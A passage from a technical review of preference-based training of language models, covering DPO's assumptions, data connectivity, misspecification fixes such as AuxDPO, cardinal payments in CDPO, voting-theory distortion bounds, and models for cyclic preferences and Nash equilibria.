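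Dumoulin and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes unlimited data and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the minimum. Their language experiment used 32,768 comparisons, for sentences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the comparisons covered a tiny fraction of the possible sentences. Training still steered the model, and they suggest two explanations. Natural sentences may occupy a small, regular part of the space of token sequences, and the pretrained model may already cover that part well. Or training may push the model in a useful direction without estimating p\* accurately.

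The second explanation would account for DPO's practical success, but it means giving up the claim that comparisons add up to a full distribution. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) lends it some support. The paper says that learning flexible densities from preference data has "remained elusive" through two decades of research, and it offers a new method based on modern density estimators. If estimating a distribution this way still needed specialised methods in 2025, ordinary DPO runs had probably not been doing it accurately as a by-product.

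A developer may not need an accurate distribution. Sun and Shen argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. That is enough for picking the best of several samples, but not for DPO's formula, in which the size of each score difference determines the policy's odds.

### Margin and connectivity

Two properties of the data affect how many comparisons a good fit needs. The first is the difference between two responses' true scores, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. A model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the score difference is smaller than the margin. A and B differ by only 0.13, so it takes about 600 direct comparisons for a 95 per cent chance that the majority favours A, while three are enough for A against D.

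The other property is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs link all the responses. If judges compare only A with B and C with D, the data fix the ratios 8:7 and 4:1 but give no information about A against C. DPO could move almost all the probability to C and D without changing its loss. Fisch and colleagues showed that probability can also shift to responses that never appear in the data. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the win rate can then fall even as the loss improves.

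When each response has its own score, connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph. It is zero if the graph is disconnected. Spreading a fixed number of comparisons over all six pairs of A, B, C and D makes connectivity 3.4 times as high as putting them all on the chain A–B, B–C, C–D. The upper bound that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the squared error in score differences shrinks by the same factor. The chain is enough to determine the score differences with unlimited data, but errors build up along it when data are scarce.

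In the synthetic tests, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing losers that were extremely easy or hard to tell from winners lowered connectivity. Replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ranks made the order easier to learn, especially from few comparisons, but it discarded the score differences needed to recover a distribution. Even spacing would make A's lead over B as large as C's lead over D, when the true score differences are 0.13 and 1.39.

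They also measured both properties on real data. They trained a linear reward model on top of a frozen Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, then tested each version on UltraFeedback pairs relabelled by a stronger reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity to test data (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8 |
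| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2 |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, which may explain why they connect poorly to UltraFeedback's general instructions. The results fit the theory loosely, because PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy, and UltraFeedback has the advantage of matching the test data. The experiment shows that labels on one set of prompts can generalise to another, but it measures only whether the model picks the right winner. A model that predicted 99 per cent for every 53 per cent preference would score as well as one that predicted 53 per cent.

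### When the policy cannot express the scores

Sharing parameters lets scattered labels average out, but a model that shares too much can't represent the average for every pair. Rafailov and colleagues' proof that DPO can express any Bradley–Terry scores assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real language model has a fixed architecture and far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest implicit rewards the model can produce, again weighting each pair by how often it appears.

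Their example has three responses, called E, F and G here, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they prefer F to E 73 per cent of the time, E to G 73 per cent, and F to G 88 per cent. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and gives E, F and G probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third.

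With β = 1, the implicit rewards of E, F and G are θ, −θ and 0, up to a shared constant. No value of θ turns these into 1, 2 and 0, because raising E's reward lowers F's by the same amount. Each kind of comparison therefore favors a different θ. Fitting only the comparisons of E with G would give θ = 1, fitting only those of E with F would give −0.5, and fitting only those of F with G would give −2.

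Now suppose the data contain 5 comparisons of E with F, 5 of F with G, and 50 of E with G. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

10[σ(2θ) − 0.269] + 50[σ(θ) − 0.731] + 5[σ(θ) − 0.119] = 0.

The solution is θ ≈ 0.40. The 50 comparisons of E with G outweigh the rest, and the policy can make E more likely only by making F less likely, so F, the best response, becomes the least likely.

| Method and counts | θ | E | F | G | Average reward |
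|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO; 5, 5 and 50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO; 10 of each | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO; 5, 5 and 50 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 1.20 |

With 10 comparisons of each pair from the same judges, DPO puts F first and raises the average reward. The calculation uses the judges' exact preference probabilities, so noise does not affect the result, and multiplying all the counts by a million would not change θ. RLHF with an accurate reward model would avoid the reversal, because it maximises the average reward of what the policy writes, minus the penalty, and can always stay at θ = 0.

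Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward and trains the offsets together with the policy. Unrestricted offsets could fit all the labels without any change to the policy, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, wouldn't change which policy RLHF produces.

In the example, a small change in θ moves probability between E and F and leaves G's probability unchanged. An equal bonus for E and F doesn't affect that shift, so AuxDPO permits it. With θ at −0.5 and a bonus of 1.5 for both, the scores become −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 for E, 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for F, and 0 for G, which are the true rewards. Every preference probability now matches, so the comparison counts no longer affect the result.

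The guarantee for AuxDPO applies when β is large and the policy stays near the reference. At β = 1 the approximation is already rough. The RLHF objective for this example is highest at θ ≈ −1, where the average reward is 1.42, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far as it should.

The gains are large on real models. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before training, 27.1 per cent after DPO, 31.7 per cent after IPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. AuxDPO's advantage was especially large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, which is what one would expect if DPO's problem is that the policy can't express the right scores. But AuxDPO also gives every training response its own offset, which could absorb mislabelled or unusual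 pairs that would otherwise distort the policy. The benchmark results don't separate this effect from the intended one. AuxDPO also reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs (81 GiB against 26 GiB).

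## The view that comparisons lack the strengths training needs

Suppose a developer collects enough comparisons on two prompts to recover the shares exactly, and both prompts give 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05 for responses A to D. One prompt asks for a café name and the other for a safe dose of a painkiller. A beats D 89 per cent of the time on both, although D is a dull name for the first prompt and a dangerous dose for the second. DPO treats the two prompts alike because they have the same implicit preference distribution.

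The strength of a preference wouldn't matter if training could perfect every answer. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that improves its café names may make its painkiller doses worse. Training then has to weigh one improvement against the other. Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparisons can't supply those weights because they are ordinal feedback, which gives only an order. They want cardinal feedback, which also measures how much better one response is. Longer rankings wouldn't help, since a ranking of ten café names contains nothing about painkillers.

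### Two developers with the same data

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider an algorithm that tries to choose the model a developer most prefers from those that training could produce. The algorithm receives any number of comparisons, each recording which of two responses to a prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no such algorithm succeeds for every possible set of models and every possible preference over them.

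The proof needs only two prompts and two models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their comparison data are identical, so the algorithm picks the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. More data can't help, because the developers would agree on every comparison.

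Proponents of this view illustrate it with two models that answer the same three prompts. On one prompt, the first model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 units. The second model gives slightly better answers to the other two prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but its answers are worse by 99.6 units in total.

What exactly is missing from the comparisons? Whitfill and Slocum show that if a developer's preferences satisfy four standard axioms, the value of a model is

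U(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y)

for some reward function r. Replacing r(x, y) with a · r(x, y) + b(x) leaves the developer's preferences unchanged, provided that a is positive and the same for every prompt. The term b(x) is harmless, like the β log Z(x) that cancels in DPO's derivation. But noiseless comparisons would also look the same if a were 1 for the café prompt and 500 for the painkiller prompt, and the best model could then be a different one. The formula itself rests on the axiom of independence, under which a good answer to one prompt is worth the same whatever the model does on the others. A developer who wants no dangerous answers at all, and cares little whether there are three or four, would violate it.

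The theorem also depends on a conflict between prompts. If training could choose the best response to each prompt separately, comparisons would be enough, because the stakes don't change which response is best. The earlier example with responses E, F and G showed how a policy with too few parameters creates such a conflict within one prompt. To look for conflicts between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27 per cent of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

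They conclude that DPO trades some prompts against others without any information about which matter more. Noisy labels could produce a similar figure. On a small set judged by several of their labellers, agreement was only about 67 per cent. If the labellers divided in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would imply a split of 79 to 21. A model that always matched the majority would then contradict about 21 per cent of single labels, and its loss on those would rise without any trade-off between prompts.

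### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much value an algorithm can lose by relying on comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and post-training as learning which strategy to use on which prompts. The model can't distinguish all prompts, so it must often use the same strategy on prompts that have different best strategies. Choosing that strategy resembles an election in which the strategies are candidates and the prompts are voters. The best strategy can differ between prompts even if all human judges agree with one another.

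Their smallest example has three prompts, three strategies and a model that can't distinguish the prompts. The values below follow the same pattern, with the strategies labelled J, K and L.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| K | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

L has the highest total although it comes first on no prompt. The last column is the Borda count, a voting rule that adds up the number of rivals each candidate beats on each prompt, and it picks J. Zhao and colleagues use this rule because earlier research found that standard RLHF amounts to the same thing. If L's value were 0.1 on every prompt, all three rankings would stay the same, but L's total would fall to 0.3, the lowest of the three. No rule that uses only the rankings can pick the candidate with the highest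 total in both cases.

The general result is a lower bound on distortion, which is the value of the best model training could have reached divided by the value of the model it did reach. For any pretrained model with m strategies and any algorithm, some set of values makes the distortion at least proportional to √m. This holds even if the algorithm can request unlimited, noise-free comparisons as it trains. The bound requires that prompts far outnumber both the strategies and the distinctions the model can draw between prompts.

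A case with 100 strategies shows where the square root comes from. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups that the model can't tell apart. Each group ranks a different strategy first and puts the others in a fixed common order. The algorithm sees these rankings and settles on some mix of strategies, in which at least one of the ten favourites has a probability of 10 per cent or less. Suppose that this neglected favourite is worth almost 1 to its own group, for which the other strategies are worth almost nothing, while prompts in the other nine groups get about 0.01 from any strategy. These values are consistent with the rankings. The trained model's average value is then at most

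0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019.

Always using the neglected strategy would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, almost six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 50.

The values in this construction are extreme. The strategies are nearly equal in value on nine-tenths of the prompts, yet the judge ranks them correctly on all 100. The model also can't distinguish high-stakes prompts from the rest, whereas a real language model can usually tell a medical question from a request for a café name. The theorem proves that bad cases exist, but not how common they are.

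The bound depends heavily on which values are allowed. Zhao and colleagues' bound holds even when the values for each prompt add up to 1. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) points out that without such an assumption, no deterministic rule has bounded distortion, and the best random rule for a large electorate picks a candidate uniformly at random. Rankings would then be useless, which is hard to reconcile with how well preference training works in practice. The paper studies more structured values, which are linear in the options' features.

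Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, where a model stops to recheck and revise its reasoning, is a real type L strategy. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were always correct, the experiment measured the downside of backtracking but left out problems that a model gets right only by backtracking.

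Including those problems might not change the result of the vote. Suppose the direct strategy solves 70 per cent of problems, and backtracking solves the same ones plus another 20 per cent. If the judge prefers the direct strategy's shorter answer whenever both are right or both are wrong, the direct strategy wins 80 per cent of the comparisons despite solving fewer problems.

### What noisy choices can restore

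Both impossibility results assume that judges always choose the better response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges sometimes err, but less often when the preference is stronger, so the two developers in Whitfill and Slocum's proof would produce different data.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, calculated how much this noise helps in an election. Each voter assigns every candidate a value between 0 and 1, and ranks the candidates according to the Plackett–Luce model. The probability of ranking X above Z is σ(κ(u_X − u_Z)), where κ measures how precisely the voter's choices follow the values. In a large electorate, the distortion of the Borda count is at most

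κ(1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

however many candidates there are. The bound is 2.2 at κ = 1 and 5.1 at κ = 5. It keeps growing as the noise fades, because voters who make almost no mistakes reveal little about how strongly they feel. Counting only first choices does much worse. At κ = 5, with 150 candidates, the distortion can reach about 70.

The voters in this analysis are people, but the mathematics also applies to prompts when a model must use one strategy for all of them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, found that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ when people's preferences differ. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace that growth to a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the reference policy would generate. They prove that without this mismatch, RLHF with clipped rewards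 has a distortion at most proportional to κ, which is the best achievable up to a constant factor.

These bounds assume that noise depends on value in the same way for every voter. For prompts, a value difference of 0.5 must produce the same split among judges whether the subject is café names or painkillers. Zhao and colleagues show that the distortion can again grow with the number of strategies, this time at least in proportion to m, if judges instead apply the Luce choice rule to the values, so that X beats Z with probability u_X / (u_X + u_Z). Under this rule, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give a preference probability of 90 per cent, as do 0.009 and 0.001, so the stakes of a prompt have no effect on the labels.

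The same Bradley–Terry scores can represent either values or their logarithms, so comparisons can't show which is right. A developer has to assume one or the other.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that either relation holds in practice. Judges would almost always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and correct health information over dangerous advice. If both improvements win 99 per cent of comparisons, Bradley–Terry gives each a score difference of 4.6. If the medical error is subtle and only 60 per cent of judges choose the correct answer, its score difference is 0.41, and the spelling fix counts for eleven times as much in training. The frequency of a choice depends on how easily judges notice a difference as well as on how much it matters, and more labels would measure that frequency more precisely without separating the two influences.

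Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, are somewhat more optimistic about ordinary comparisons. In synthetic tests with known values, their Bradley–Terry model learned something about the size of differences in value as well as their direction, which they attribute partly to the smoothness of neural networks. But they warn that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, it provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. DPO has this problem between any two prompts, because both responses in a pair always answer the same prompt. Any common scale has to come from the assumed noise model and from what the network shares between prompts.

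### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collect the missing strengths by asking labellers to pick the better response and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five labellers gave over 25,000 such judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between models, and from an Anthropic dataset of conversations. They estimated that stating a payment added 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each example. In the resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, one response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the labeller valued a proper answer at 6.34. The better of two accurate descriptions of the nuclear family was valued at only 0.13.

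They train on these payments with cardinal DPO, or CDPO, whose loss for a pair is

L = (g − w)²,

where g is the gap in implicit reward and w is the payment after rescaling. If every w were 1/2, this would be the IPO loss. CDPO therefore keeps IPO's finite gap but sets a different one for each pair. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate payments for every pair of responses to every prompt, maximising the average reward selects the developer's preferred model.

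On held-out pairs, the squared error between the implicit reward gaps and the payments was 56 per cent lower for CDPO than for DPO. The CDPO paper presents this as evidence that the payments contain information that Bradley–Terry misses. However, CDPO trains directly on squared error, while the hard labels in DPO push its gaps to grow without limit. CDPO would probably have had some advantage even if the payments contained no information beyond which response was preferred. A comparison with IPO could have separated the effect of the training loss from the effect of any extra information in the payments, but the paper compares CDPO only with DPO.

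Another argument against Bradley–Terry is that the overall distribution of payments is more peaked than a logistic curve and has thinner tails. This evidence is weak because Bradley–Terry describes the noise in repeated judgements of the same pair and doesn't restrict how strengths vary between pairs.

A smaller experiment tests the trade-off argument more directly. Labellers compared responses from two models that differed on only three prompts, stated payments, and then said which model they preferred overall. The trained policy was a mixture of the two models with one adjustable weight. If each model gives one fixed answer to each prompt, DPO puts more weight on the model whose responses were preferred on more prompts, while CDPO puts more weight on the one with the larger total payment.

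CDPO favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent, with both counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. Preference strengths clearly helped in those cases, but counting wins was usually enough.

Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback pairs in a simulation that used a reward model in place of human labellers. CDPO was given the exact difference in reward between the two responses, while DPO was given only which one scored higher. CDPO reached a 50 per cent higher average reward, and its average after 2,000 steps was higher than DPO's after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large reward differences. However, the reward model's labels contained no mistakes, so DPO had no disagreement from which to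 infer strengths, and the test compared perfect information about strength with none.

The results with real payments are less clear. The first five rows of the table show how often the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward, and the last row shows the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

| Measure | DPO (%) | CDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1 | 51.6 |
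| Weighted by payment | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Differences of substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Differences of style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, as the theory predicts. But random guessing would score 50 per cent on the unweighted measure, so neither method had learned much about which response people prefer. The results also varied greatly with β. At β = 0.01, CDPO scored 65 per cent on all pairs and DPO 50 per cent, while at β = 0.25 both scored 34 per cent, far worse than guessing. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these scores. On MMLU, TruthfulQA and AGIEval, which test knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

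### Money as a common scale

Payments solve the trade-off problem only if a payment of five means an improvement five times as valuable as a payment of one. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a labeller. The labellers never had to pay, so they may have overstated their amounts. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor on every prompt, the trade-offs would stay the same, because all rewards would be multiplied by a constant. But exaggerating more about medical questions than about style would distort the trade-offs.

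Combining different labellers' values is harder. Some labellers used money, and others measured each improvement against a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum put these on one scale by dividing each labeller's values by their standard deviation. Each training pair had only one labeller, so this would have scaled down the values of anyone who happened to receive more serious prompts. The labellers were also valuing answers to other people's questions, and those answers may matter more to the person who asked.

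In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked with four AI assistants and then bid real money, stating the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers selected one assistant at random and sold the participant a subscription at the cost of providing it, but only if the bid was at least that high. A bid couldn't change the price, so participants had no reason to misstate what the subscription was worth to them. These bids measure preferences over models directly, but they don't show which responses made one model more valuable.

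Even sincere prices can conflict with choices. In experiments in the 1970s, people often chose a safer gamble but put a higher price on a riskier one. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* (2026) reports the same pattern in four language models across 28 pairs of gambles. A developer who uses a language model as the judge could therefore get different preferences by asking for prices instead of choices. CardinalPrefs avoids outright contradictions because labellers rank and price the responses together, but the size of a payment may still depend on how the question is asked.

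Kaufmann and colleagues compared stated preference strengths with disagreement among annotators on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair. Adding annotators' labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised a reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using the level of agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement was therefore the more useful signal for predicting which response is better. Trade-offs between prompts, however, require a signal that reflects how important each improvement is, and the test doesn't establish whether agreement or stated strength does this better.

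Developers may not need many cardinal labels. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps distortion below a constant by combining rankings with a few numerical values. The number of values needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges could flag especially bad responses or state the size of particular preferences. The guarantee depends on accurate values, so developers would still need to find a sound scale.

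*GOPO* (2026) argues instead that training should use only the order of rewards, because reward models learn from ordinal comparisons and the size of their rewards may be unreliable. This may make training more robust, but ranking responses within each prompt still doesn't show which prompts matter more.

Standard GRPO also loses that information, even when the rewards are accurate. For each prompt, it subtracts the average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With two responses, rewards of 0 and 100 become −1 and 1, and so do rewards of 0 and 0.2. The medical correction and the minor improvement in Whitfill and Slocum's example would then count equally, regardless of how much people were willing to pay for each.

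## The view that a single score per response is the real limit

CDPO uses payments to set how large the reward gap between two responses should be, but it still gives each response a single implicit reward and compares responses by subtraction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, argue that one number per response, whatever its size, can't capture the richness of human judgement. They keep the pairwise data but replace the single scores.

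### Why the log-odds must add up

Bradley–Terry log-odds are differences of scores. Adding r_A − r_B to r_B − r_C cancels r_B, so

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

The rule holds along a chain of any length, and a chain that returns to its starting point must add up to zero.

Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. Each comparison has log-odds of 0.85, so the total is 2.54, whereas the Bradley–Terry model requires a total of zero. From the first two comparisons, the model predicts that A beats C 84 per cent of the time, but the judges choose A over C only 30 per cent of the time.

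If the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each response wins 70 per cent of its comparisons with one rival and 30 per cent with the other, or half overall. The best fit therefore gives all three the same score. Every prediction is 0.5 and the average loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, while a model that could predict 0.7 for each link would reach

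−[0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3] ≈ 0.611.

More labels, or soft labels of 0.7, would not close this gap. DPO's best policy would still be the reference policy, the same as if the judges had tossed a coin every time.

With unequal counts, the result can be more misleading. Suppose comparisons of C with A are a tenth as common as each of the other two kinds. The best fit then predicts that A beats C 78 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO's policy produces A 99.8 per cent of the time. The response the policy produces most often depends on which comparison is rarest. If that were A against B, B would take A's place.

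### How consistent judges produce a cycle

A cycle can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks the responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785, and a majority cycle is now called a Condorcet cycle.

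These voters produce majorities of only 67 per cent. Consistent judges could not produce a 70 per cent cycle, because each judge's ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in it. At least one judge in ten would need to have circular preferences, perhaps because they judge each pair on a different quality.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of language models' performance, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters choosing between models. In 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, at least one trio of measures produced a majority cycle. The search covered every trio of six measures and every trio of models, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't show that a typical trio has one.

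Cycles turn the usual complaint about pairs around. Sun and colleagues object that a winner-and-loser label records less than a distribution over the candidate set. But a collection of such labels can record a cycle, and no distribution over the candidates can reproduce one through its ratios. For the 70 per cent cycle, the distribution would need

p_A/p_B = p_B/p_C = p_C/p_A = 7/3.

The product of the three ratios is always 1, but these preferences would require it to be (7/3)³, or about 12.7. No implicit preference distribution exists, so neither a soft target nor a listwise loss over the candidates can preserve the cycle. Ten responses also have 45 pairwise preference probabilities, while a distribution over them has only nine free numbers, so it cannot represent every possible set of preferences.

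A less symmetrical panel shows what a single score per response loses. Suppose two judges in five rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. The table compares their preferences with the best-fitting single scores and with the ratios of first-choice shares, which are 40 per cent for A, 20 for B and 40 for C.

| Pair | Judges | Best single scores | Ratios of first choices |
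|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The single scores reverse two of the three majority preferences. They rank A highest, so DPO with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy produces A about 93 per cent of the time, even though most judges prefer C to A.

### Vectors in place of scores

Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model (GPM) gives each response a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers, a and b, and the log-odds of the first response beating the second are

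s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two preference probabilities add up to 1. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − a₂, the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model.

Letting b vary makes cycles possible. When the embeddings are points on a circle of radius 1, s is the sine of the angle from the first response to the second. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each link in the cycle has s = 0.866, which gives a preference probability of 0.704. This is almost exactly the cycle that single scores couldn't fit. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions, embeddings can represent any set of pairwise log-odds. The model also needs to process each response only once, whereas a model that takes two responses together as input can represent cycles but has to process every pair.

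To test the GPM, they built cycles of preferences from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They changed the criterion from one comparison to the next, so one response might beat a second on honesty while the second beat a third on helpfulness. On four datasets of 216 to 363 examples, a Bradley–Terry model based on Gemma 2B predicted 50.0 to 62.9 per cent of the preferences correctly, while the GPM predicted all of them correctly.

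Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, but no ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle, so single scores could reach at most about 67 per cent accuracy. The experiment confirms that embeddings can represent cycles, but it gives no evidence that judges' preferences are cyclic, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria.

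The GPM also raised the average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with Gemma 2B and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. But RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better of two responses, and single scores can express either choice, so the gain may come from the embeddings' extra flexibility in training.

The results for language models trained with the GPM are mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds, using either a GPM or a Bradley–Terry model to judge its responses. In all four final comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, the GPM led to a higher raw win rate but a lower win rate after correction for length. In one comparison, using the GPM instead of the Bradley–Terry model raised the raw rate from 40.9 to 41.6 per cent, lowered the corrected rate from 42.6 to 39.5 per cent, and increased the average response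 length from 1,948 to 2,385 tokens.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Many sets of responses might contain both a clear winner and a cycle among the rest. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the GPM can't always represent both. On the circle, a response beats only those within a half-turn on one side of it, and three responses that form a cycle can't all fit within a half-turn. Extra dimensions help, but for any fixed number of them, there are some cycles in which no outside response can beat every member.

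Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds the two kinds of preference together:

s = (r₁ − r₂) + cyclic term,

where the cyclic term is a GPM score. Because that term is bounded, a response with a high enough r beats every other response, however complicated the cycle among them. The first part is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid model on sets of four responses from UltraFeedback. In each set, one response beat the other three, and those three formed a cycle. Accuracy rose from about 50 to 75 per cent as the models learned to recognise the winner, which appears in three of the six pairs, and then towards 100 per cent for those that also learned the cycle. The hybrid learned to recognise the winner faster than a four-dimensional GPM and was more accurate at the end. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle.

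The advantage was much smaller on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench:

| Base model | Bradley–Terry (%) | Best GPM (%) | Best hybrid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

With Llama, single scores did as well as the GPM. Small design choices mattered almost as much as the hybrid structure. For example, removing the requirement that embeddings have length 1 raised the average by 0.58 points in a version of the Llama hybrid with a larger cyclic part.

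The two parts don't separate cleanly in practice, either. The theory requires the embeddings to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore have learned some of the ranking.

### What to aim for when no response is best

If preferences among A, B and C form a cycle, then whichever of them a policy always gives, most judges will prefer another. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats the problem as a game between two policies, each optimized to produce the response that judges prefer. At the Nash equilibrium, neither policy can raise its chance of being preferred by changing, so no other policy beats the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

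Voting theorists call the same solution a maximal lottery. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the two are the same when there is a single prompt, a finite set of candidates and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) states that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies Arrow's axioms, a set of conditions for fair voting that no deterministic rule can meet.

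For the 70 per cent cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a probability of one third. DPO reaches the same policy from a uniform reference policy, but only because it learns nothing from the labels. For the panel of five, the Nash policy gives A and B 20 per cent each and C 60 per cent. Any single response wins exactly half of its comparisons against this policy. DPO's policy, which gives A 93 per cent, would lose about 59 per cent of comparisons to a policy that always answered C.

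A developer can't compute this solution directly for all possible texts, so training approaches it through self-play. In one method, the model repeatedly samples responses from its current policy, compares them with one another, and raises the probability of those that win more than half the time. The preference model used for these comparisons must be able to represent cycles, because if it gave each response a single score, the highest-scoring response would always win.

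A Nash policy doesn't necessarily preserve minority preferences. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, when there is no penalty and there are no ties, the policy gives more than one response only if no single response beats every other by a majority. In the running example, A beats B with 53 per cent of judgements and beats C and D by larger margins, so the Nash policy always answers A. DPO with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy would answer B 35 per cent of the time.

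### How common cycles are

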